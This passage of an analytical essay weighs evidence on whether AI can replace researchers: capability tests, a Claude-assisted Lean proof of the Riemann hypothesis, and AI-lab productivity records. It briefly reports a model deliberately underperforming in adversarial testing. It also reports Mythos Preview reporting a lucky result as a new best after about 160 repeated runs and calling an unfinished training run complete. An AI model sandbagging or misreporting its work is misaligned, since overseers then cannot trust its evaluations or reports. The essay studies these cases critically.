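| 1 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 17.4 |
| No limit | 2 | 20 |

As *n* grows, the second term in the brackets vanishes and the ratio approaches 1/(1 − *e*). If the set-up had only an even chance of being adequate, even a million failures can at most double the odds that the claim of inability is true. Someone who gave that claim a 75% chance beforehand would end at 86%. With *e* at 0.95, the same person would end above 98%, and three failures would produce most of that increase. The earlier rule for a run without successes has no such ceiling, because it limits the success rate only in the set-up the tester used.

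The ceiling exists because every repeat shares the fault of the first attempt. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), even when they could handle a million. Repeating the faulty tests would never have revealed it. Anthropic had to correct the setting and rerun the tests on Opus 4.6 to learn that the corrected scores did not change its earlier conclusions.

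Failures in several different set-ups are much stronger evidence than repeated failures in one. Five failures in one set-up with *e* at 0.5 give a ratio of 2. If the five failures come from five set-ups, each with an independent 0.5 chance of being adequate, each failure gives a ratio of about 1.7, and together they give about 13. This assumes that the set-ups do not share a flaw. Five prompts in the same scaffold without memory would be closer to one set-up than to five, because they would all share the lack of memory.

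### Whether tests can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a system can do, but never an upper bound. A failure proves little because testers have no principled way to tell whether they got the best out of the system, and more training or a better scaffold may always change the result. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, which exploited only 5% of a certain type of software weakness in its first test. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. They add that a system that narrowly fails at each part of a task might still pick up the missing skill from material it sees while working.

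A system may also underperform on purpose, as Business Standard reports that Astra sometimes did in adversarial testing. A deliberate failure is not evidence that the system can't do the task.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can't *prove* an upper limit, because the ratio in the formula is finite unless *e* is exactly 1, and nobody can be that sure of their elicitation. But tests can still provide strong evidence that a capability is missing, though they say otherwise. Their claim is true of a first attempt with a plain scaffold, such as the one that produced the 5%, but not when capable people have spent months on many different approaches and have all failed at the same point.

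Barnett and Thiergart's own argument about the misuse of AI by criminals supplies another reason. They accept that testers need to consider only what people could get out of a system, not everything that might lie hidden in it. Replacing researchers is similar, because a laboratory can benefit only from abilities that it, or the AI itself, manages to bring out. If nobody could elicit an ability with any amount of money and effort, the laboratory would still depend on its researchers as much as before.

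Varied tests can also show which ability is missing. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent in a simulated world that fails to fetch a reward from behind a wall. The agent may not understand that hidden things still exist, may forget which wall to look behind, or may be unable to steer around the wall. If it steers and remembers well in other tasks, it probably doesn't understand that hidden things still exist, and one can predict that it will fail at other tasks that require this understanding. The researchers built a statistical model on this principle and applied it to 68 agents from a competition. Some had noticeably different levels of eyesight and navigation, which an overall score would have hidden. The method is harder to apply to research because there is no agreed list of the abilities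 a good project needs, and it can identify a missing ability only if someone has thought to include it.

Anthropic made an informal argument of this type about Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its models had recurring faults, such as making strange choices that no human researcher would and answering direct questions wrongly. Several full-time employees had worked on these faults for months, and the company did not believe that better elicitation would generally remove them. This is much better evidence of a limit than a failed chat, because the employees had every tool and a strong motive to succeed. It still falls short of *e* = 1. Two months earlier, a new scaffold had more than doubled Opus 4.6's result on the kernel task and surpassed what Anthropic's standard tools could get from it.

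### What a system can do at best and what it does every time

A model that sometimes succeeds at a task may not do so reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this difference with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and got at least one right answer in every family, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time. Among all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

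Occasional slips would explain much of the drop for the best models. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time if its errors are independent. The results therefore give little sign of a class of easy questions that the best models can never answer. However, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the slips were not spread evenly. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so these figures do not measure the error rate in everyday use. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says the leading models made significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

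Critics of Astra's launch made a related complaint. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use the word "benchmaxxing" for running a test repeatedly under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. Such a score describes performance under ideal conditions and may mislead a customer. But the highest score is the relevant one for testing a claim that AI *cannot* do the task, if the success is genuine.

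Which of the two matters for replacing researchers depends on how easily someone can check the work. On the kernel task, the computer measures the speed, so a laboratory can run the model 30 times and keep the best result. It can do the same with proofs that a computer can check, an area where AI has done impressive work. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In most research, though, checking a conclusion takes nearly as long as reaching it, and one unnoticed error can spoil everything after it. An AI that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete fifty steps without an error only 22% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten of its own errors, that rises to 86%. People make errors too, so a fair comparison would count the errors that remain after the AI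 and the person have each checked their own work.

Whether AI can replace researchers depends more on its reliability than on its best performance, and a large part of reliability is noticing one's own mistakes. Anthropic gives examples of this weakness in Mythos Preview. After optimising a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them with identical code, until it got a lucky measurement of 7.473 microseconds. It recorded this as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. In another session, a user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row, and the model gave two confident answers that contradicted each other. It could have tested the question from the start, but it did so only when the user told it to, and then it found the right answer almost at once.

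## What anecdotes and single achievements show

An anecdote is a report of one case that the teller has chosen. "Claude found the flaw in my experiment" is an anecdote, and so is "Claude invented a function that doesn't exist". Anecdotes are often true, but the listener has only the teller's word for what happened and doesn't know which other cases the teller could have told instead. In a documented case, other people can test the result themselves and read how it came about, including the prompts, the failed attempts and the corrections.

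One genuine success refutes the claim that AI can never do something, but it doesn't show how often AI succeeds. That requires the number of attempts, which even well-documented anecdotes often omit. The solution is the same whether the model found it on the first try or the thousandth. Heavy use also produces many anecdotes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask a model ten million questions a day, and that one answer in 100,000 is brilliant and another one in 100,000 is absurd. That would produce about a hundred of each every day, so people could collect plenty of either without learning what the model usually does.

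### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest single case so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 and said he had found it with Claude, the company's AI.

Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

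Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of ½. The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √*x* log *x*. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions.

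Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013, reduces the need to check proofs repeatedly by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Mathematicians write the statement and every step of the argument in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic. Mistakes are still possible, because a file can pass while proving a different statement from the one its author intended, or while relying on an extra assumption. Logan (2025), in *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, announced code that compiled fully and contained none of Lean's markers for missing steps, but the hypothesis remained open for another nineteen months.

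The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof a day after its release, on four grounds:

1. The statement is the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it twenty months before the proof appeared.
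2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
4. The steps are valid. Several checkers, which different people wrote in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that set theory is sound.

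Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel checked about 1.5 million definitions and lemmas without an error. Sutherland (2026), at MIT, published the results of similar checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the verdict comes from the checking programs, which anyone can run without Claude. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted that version too.

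### What the mathematician did and what the AI did

Lean checks code the same way whoever wrote it, so the certificate does not show whether a person or a machine found the proof. Anyone can inspect the proof, but the account of how it was found comes almost entirely from Alpöge, who took part in the work. Anthropic declined to comment and did not make him available, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

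Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof, which settled a similar question in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of transformations, and that Claude calculated how many were needed. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to *X*, Claude suggested √*X* transformations, which is a thousand when *X* is a million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on the division of labour. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work to the corresponding real one, and then Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

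Alpöge also admits that he is not yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out. He took his description of them from a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense", so his account of the details is unreliable. The admission is still good evidence that Claude's share was large, because he could hardly have supplied mathematics that he has not yet mastered. He has a reason to praise Claude, because he works for the company that sells it, which had gone public the day before. But the admission also reduces his own credit for solving the most famous problem in his field.

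OpenAI deserves some of the credit. On 6 October it announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline begins with an idea from that announcement and ends 41 days later, on 16 November. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls the remaining step a "very big leap forward", so OpenAI's result had not made the rest routine.

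One way to assign credit is to ask what would have happened without each contributor. There would almost certainly have been no such proof in 2026 without Claude, and there might have been none without Alpöge. Both can be indispensable by this test, so it makes no sense to say that the AI did 70% of the work and the person 30%. The question for replacement is whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge.

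There is a little evidence about what Claude did with less direction. In August 2026 Anthropic asked it to try the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the attempt still raised the share of zeros proven to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. Claude's success in November suggests that Alpöge's direction mattered, but OpenAI's result had appeared in between, and the November model may have been better. Anthropic could investigate this by running the November model several times with OpenAI's result, but without Alpöge's ideas or the finished proof, and seeing whether any run finds a proof.

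Even if it failed, that would not prove that a person was indispensable. If Alpöge picked the right direction from a hundred promising ones, a company with enough chips could have Claude try all hundred and use Lean to check the proofs. But this search could not replace him if Claude would never have listed the right direction.

Credit has also become a practical problem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to pay because it wrote its rules before AI could do such work. In an earlier dispute over OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one, according to Scientific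 American. OpenAI denied this. The Lean certificate would be equally valid either way, but if the allegation were true, people outside OpenAI would have helped choose the problem.

### Which claims the proof refutes

The Riemann proof refutes the claim that AI can only repeat what it has read, because no correct proof existed for it to copy. Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shared a draft of more than 900 pages, written without AI, but Mowshowitz describes it as a distinct approach. People have since used AI to find possible problems in that draft, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem*. If Alpöge's account is even roughly right, the proof also shows that AI can contribute an essential idea to a hard open problem.

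Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that for decades people had named this problem, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is a good answer to the suspicion that AI solves only those famous problems that happen to suit it, because nobody could have picked the target after seeing which problems AI solved. The solution also came sooner than people expected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further problem on the Clay Institute's list would be solved by the end of the year. But naming a problem in advance does not establish a success rate. Williams also mentions that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, but calculating a success rate would require dividing that number by the number of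 problems its models tried.

The task claim is about work done without help, so the proof as a whole is not a counterexample to it, but parts of the proof probably are. Writing out a known argument in Lean is a well-specified task, and Williams thinks that 17 million lines is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Alpöge cannot have dictated that much in a few weeks, although we would need a record of the sessions to know how often he stepped in. The proof does not refute the project claim, because a person chose the problem and guided the approach. It does not refute the staff claim either, because a laboratory needs a steady supply of results in many kinds of work. Nor does it refute the permanent claim, but defenders of that claim can no longer cite great unsolved problems in mathematics as something only people can help to solve.

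Some mathematicians say that an important part of the work is still missing. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent user of Lean, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page explanation with the help of three AI systems, but it still rests on thirteen statements that the draft does not prove. Not everyone added this requirement after the proof was found. McBurnett notes that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had already argued in a lecture that summer that the profession should value explaining proofs more and finding them first less. The lack of an explanation supports the claim that AI has not yet explained this proof to mathematicians, but it does not make the proof any less of a discovery, since a person would still get credit for a correct proof that others found hard to read.

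### Claims that shrank on inspection

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, and in the first weeks some of them claimed that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and concluded that the contributions were real, but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood".

According to Anthropic, some apparent discoveries turned out to be the reliable execution of an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, the credit became less clear once the company considered the full timeline. A user who sees an idea in a model's output may not know that a colleague suggested it in the same project a week earlier. First impressions of AI's help are unreliable in other ways too, and developers have been wrong about whether it made them faster.

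The smaller contributions can still be evidence against the task claim, which says that AI cannot take an approach a person specified and carry out several hours of work on it without further help. They are not evidence against the project claim, because the person did the planning.

Anthropic adds that its "focus on positive claims provides some selection bias". Even if people overestimated an AI's contribution as often as they underestimated it, the contributions they reported as major would mostly be overestimates, so most would look smaller when checked. Nobody checks the contributions that seemed minor, although some of those would look larger. Anthropic's check therefore shows that early claims of AI breakthroughs are unreliable, but it is much weaker evidence that the staff overestimate AI in general. Anthropic also judged the claims itself, and the system card does not describe them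 individually, so outsiders can't tell whether the company was too strict.

### Three failures at Anthropic

In the same card, Anthropic gives three examples of how Mythos Preview falls short of its researchers. In one, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting optimisations for graphics chips to a different kind of AI chip. The model wrote a long document with interactive figures, and over 38 turns the user caught four factual errors. The model had not checked which solution the company's own models use, so the tutorial's central argument was irrelevant to them. When the user asked for a "triple-check", it found four more errors, including a function it had made up. It also reported that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far.

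The second story is the contradiction, described earlier, about whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model first answered correctly, but it invented an explanation for some code that seemed to assume otherwise. It then reversed its answer because of a line of outdated documentation that it recalled.

The third is the search for a lucky measurement, in which the model labelled many of its roughly 160 repeated runs "grind". Its "new best" was about two standard deviations better than its typical result. If the noise is normally distributed, a single run has about a 2.3% chance of doing that well, but 160 runs of identical code have a 97% chance of including at least one that does. The model kept its best result and ignored how many runs it had tried, which is the same mistake people make when they argue from anecdotes.

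Anthropic found these examples by using Claude to search internal reports of problems with Claude for cases that were representative of wider issues and easy to share. Claude also summarised the cases, and people then reviewed them. Because the search covered only problem reports, it could find only failures. Leaving out cases that were hard to share may have removed failures in secret research, which would be better evidence about whether AI can replace researchers than a faulty tutorial is. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake, it may have overlooked it in this search too, and the reviewers could not add examples they never saw.

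The three stories refute the claim that Mythos Preview can always be trusted to check its own work. They also point to a particular weakness, since in the first two the model reached the right answer once the user made it look. They cannot show how often this happens or whether people do better. Human researchers also misremember documentation and repeat measurements until they like the result. Anthropic believes, from months of experience with its models, that they make strange choices a human researcher would not. Three examples would not be enough to establish that. Anyone who dismisses the staff's breakthrough stories as hand-picked should discount these failures for the same reason.

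### Questions that turn an anecdote into evidence

To judge a single case, it is most useful to know who chose it, how many attempts there were, what help the AI had, who checked the result, and what a person would have done. In the same card, Anthropic describes an outside test of Mythos Preview and provides more of this information than most anecdotes do. The testers gave an early version of the model a machine-learning task with five key unpublished insights. It rediscovered four of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two.

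The testers chose the task, so nobody picked this success out of many failures. But it may be the kind of task that suits AI, because it was well-scoped, gave fast feedback and had answers that were easy to verify.

Anthropic does not give the number of attempts, which matters for comparing the models. If six discoveries had fallen at random among the two models' ten chances, Mythos Preview would have made at least four of them about 26% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview is the better researcher, but much stronger evidence that it can find such insights at all, because a system without that ability would be unlikely to find four by luck.

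The model could not have learned the answers from published work. The researchers who designed the task knew the answers and read the record of what the model did. They found that it tested hypotheses and fixed failures competently, but judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. These weaknesses, together with a tight time limit, kept it from reaching the fifth insight.

The human comparison is the weakest part. The testers estimated, from people's work on a simplified version of the task, that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to find, test and implement the insights the model found. But they did not directly measure people on the full task, so nobody knows how many engineers would have missed the fifth insight too.

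## What records of AI development show

AI companies keep records of their everyday work, such as who wrote each line of code, what staff asked their agents to do, and how they trained each model. Unlike anecdotes, these records include ordinary days and failures, so they can give a success rate. But they describe people and AI working together in whatever arrangement the company chose, and seldom show what either would have done alone.

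### AI in the training of AI

After a language model has learned from text, its makers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. This stage, called post-training, requires example answers and grades for the model's attempts, and people used to provide most of these. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method that gave much of this work to a model. The model answered a question, criticised its answer against a written list of principles and rewrote it, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers, as human raters had done, and chose the one that better fitted the principles. People still wrote the principles, and human raters judged how helpful the answers were.

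Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite this work as an example of AI-generated training data, which they say is increasingly important. So AI has been replacing people in AI development for about four years, but it has mostly replaced raters. Researchers got cheaper grades and still decided what the grades should reward.

Models now do more skilled parts of the job. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues add that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention this.

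If OpenAI's account is right, AI now plays some part in building AI. But "helped" could mean that Sol ran a long procedure after a single instruction, which would count against the task claim, or that it did a hundred small jobs that people then put together, which would not. The number of weeks saved is an estimate, because nobody trained Luna a second time without Sol. The omission means that a system card that mentions no such work is poor evidence that AI did none.

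### Code and output at Anthropic

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before the preview release of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are also counted.

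The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, when the amount was steady. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

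Anthropic also describes one piece of work in enough detail to compare with the task claim. A routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible. It also reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. Owen's interviewees said that this kind of troubleshooting takes up much of a researcher's week. Anthropic chose the example, but its records suggest that such successes are not rare. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's sessions succeeded 76% of the time in May, up from 26% six months earlier. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Another copy of Claude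 judged the sessions, so any mistakes that Claude tends to overlook would have raised the score.

### Agents at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI defines the automated research intern it announced in September 2026 as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

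By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the ratio was below one. The ratio tracks how much staff use agents well, but it is a poor measure of what they get from them, because eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem.

The success rates tell us more. An update in November, also called *Research acceleration*, covers the tasks that agents completed on their own:

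| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are strong evidence against the task claim, which a single genuine success would refute. Even if OpenAI had wrongly counted most of the successes, some would very probably remain. The figures also show how little the "intern" milestone requires. It includes tasks of a few days, but OpenAI's definition doesn't say how often the system has to succeed, and it allows people to direct the work. A system could therefore meet the milestone even though agents working alone still fail at about two thirds of the tasks that would take most of a day.

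OpenAI's September data, which run from January to July, count a task as a success whether or not a person helped. In the last six months of that data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Counting all of these successes as the AI's own work would badly overstate what it did without help.

### How OpenAI estimated success

OpenAI used an AI classifier, rather than human graders, to assess the thousands of sessions behind its September figures. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken to do them. It excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish, and any point on its graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

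Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly change the reported success rate. OpenAI does not say how many sessions it dropped, but suppose the classifier labels 30 of 100 sessions as successes, 30 as failures and 40 as uncertain. The reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere between 30% and 70%. The dropped sessions are unlikely to be typical, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an experiment was worth doing. OpenAI revised its method for the November update, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

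The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. In the November data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

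This spread makes the rise from 23% to 46% harder to interpret. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and staff went from giving them only coding to giving them two fifths monitoring and three fifths coding, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to about 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. The September report gives this warning some support, because it lists technical help and monitoring, which have the two highest success rates just mentioned, among the areas where use had grown especially fast. But OpenAI also found that staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would hold the success rate down. To separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks, OpenAI could publish the monthly success rate for each kind of work,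 or give the March and October models the same tasks.

### From doing the work to replacing the workers

People often cite figures like these to argue that AI does most of the work and can therefore replace researchers. This follows only if AI does most of the work of research and not just most of the typing, if its output is what moves research forward, and if it can take over whatever people still do.

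The 80% figure is a share of merged code, and research involves much besides code. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports a broader measure from Anthropic, by which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Every task that Anthropic measured had some human involvement.

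But suppose that AI really did take over 80% of the work and did it ten times as fast. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it would now take 0.2 for the people's part and 0.8/10 for the AI's:

*speed-up* = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

If AI does 80% of a job ten times as fast as before and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI does only half of the work, the same tenfold speed makes the job 1.8 times as fast. As with the 1,000-hour project described earlier, the people's share limits the gain. In the first case, the job can never go more than five times as fast, however fast the AI becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

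People may still do a small but indispensable part of the work. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, although models helped carry out those ideas. Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. A few interviews cannot establish a trend, and people may claim too much credit for shared ideas, but the answers about pre-training changed within a single generation of models.

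The companies' records don't show that people are needed for the work they still do, because a person was always present. The records show that AI can do the tasks delegated to it under supervision. Evidence that it can replace people would require results from work that nobody supervised.

Sceptics can also misread these records as evidence that AI cannot plan research. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. But the company may have people set priorities for safety reasons, even if AI could choose them well. The small fraction is also weak evidence about who does the planning. Owen's interviewees said that planning takes people little time, and a research plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out. Planning would therefore probably be a small fraction of the agents' text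 even if they did all of it.

### What staff would give up

OpenAI addressed replacement more directly by asking 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In a separate question about computing power, the median was 30% of the team's supply.

If a team of six with agents is as good as a team of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, much less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The two companies have different tools, and people may want to keep their colleagues for reasons other than output. The wording of the questions may also matter, because people may say that AI makes them four times as productive without considering that they should then be willing to give up three quarters of their team.

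The answer means that the typical respondent thinks a smaller team with today's agents could match the full team without them. That is partial replacement compared with a time before the agents existed. It does not mean that OpenAI could dismiss 40% of its researchers and keep its present pace, because that pace already includes the agents' contribution.

In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The question closely resembles OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which compares a model's impact with that of a mid-career engineer assistant. The researchers were not asked whether the model could work without them.

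### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, calculated what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies for research (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, but the calculation shows which ones matter.

Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If every project still needed the same mix of code and other work, cutting coding time to zero could only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. Anthropic's code rose eightfold, so its researchers cannot simply be doing the same projects faster. They must be using code more freely, or writing code they would once have done without. In an example Anthropic gives from April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The supervising engineer thought that a person would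 have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of progress would be wrong because nobody would have spent four years on them.

Kwa uses a standard formula from economics in which code and other work each contribute to research, and more of one partly makes up for less of the other:

*research output* = *code*^β × *other work*^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time a researcher used to spend coding. If β is one half, and the researcher produces eight times as much code but does the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The result changes little if code substitutes for other work somewhat more or less easily than this formula assumes.

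The estimated gain in a researcher's output falls more if each line of code is worth less. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, although that estimate is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain in a researcher's output falls to about two times. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone. Help from AI with reading, planning or analysis would raise that estimate.

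### How four times the output can mean less than twice the progress

In April 2026, a month after its staff had reported a fourfold gain in output, Anthropic stated that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. Both statements can be true because, as Anthropic warns in its safety policy, more output need not bring a proportional gain in progress, for example when experiments have to wait for chips. Researchers also tend to try the most promising ideas first, so additional experiments are worth less on average. Anthropic added that the acceleration was mostly in engineering and much less in research judgement.

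Kwa notes that Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate, so the following is a reconstruction and not the company's own calculation. The simplest assumption is a constant elasticity. This means that a 1% increase in researchers' output always raises the pace of progress by the same percentage, ε:

*increase in progress* = (*increase in output*)^ε

Both increases are multiples, so a doubling is 2. The formula holds computing power fixed. The result depends heavily on ε:

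| ε | Progress if output is 4 times as high | Output needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 times | 38 times |
| 0.30 | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.50 | 2.0 times | 4 times |
| 0.55 | 2.1 times | 3.5 times |

If the staff's fourfold estimate is right, Anthropic's statement can be true only if the elasticity is below 0.5. An elasticity of about 0.19 would make progress 1.3 times as fast. Kwa uses a value of 0.55, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With that value, a true fourfold gain would more than double the speed of progress, so Anthropic's statement could be right only if the staff had overestimated. Kwa's 2.8-fold gain would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. We can't tell from the published figures whether the staff overestimated or the extra output was worth little, because either would produce the same modest speed-up.

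If the elasticity is low, so that additional output adds little to progress, then losing output would also slow progress only slightly. At an elasticity of 0.19, halving the researchers' output would slow progress by 12%, compared with 32% at an elasticity of 0.55. The argument that AI has barely accelerated research because labour hardly matters is therefore also a reason to think that a laboratory could manage with far fewer people. The formula should not be extended to a laboratory with no people, since nobody has observed one.

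### Measuring progress directly

Measuring progress directly is better than inferring it from output. METR had an unusual chance to do this when Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated their own gain at around 12 times on average.

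Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stresses that this share is very uncertain. On that estimate, AI would have multiplied the pace by roughly 1.7. A 12-fold gain in output would then imply an elasticity of about 0.2, close to the lowest value in the table. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence. With Greenblatt's elasticity of 0.55, a 2.6-fold gain in output would be enough to explain the same acceleration.

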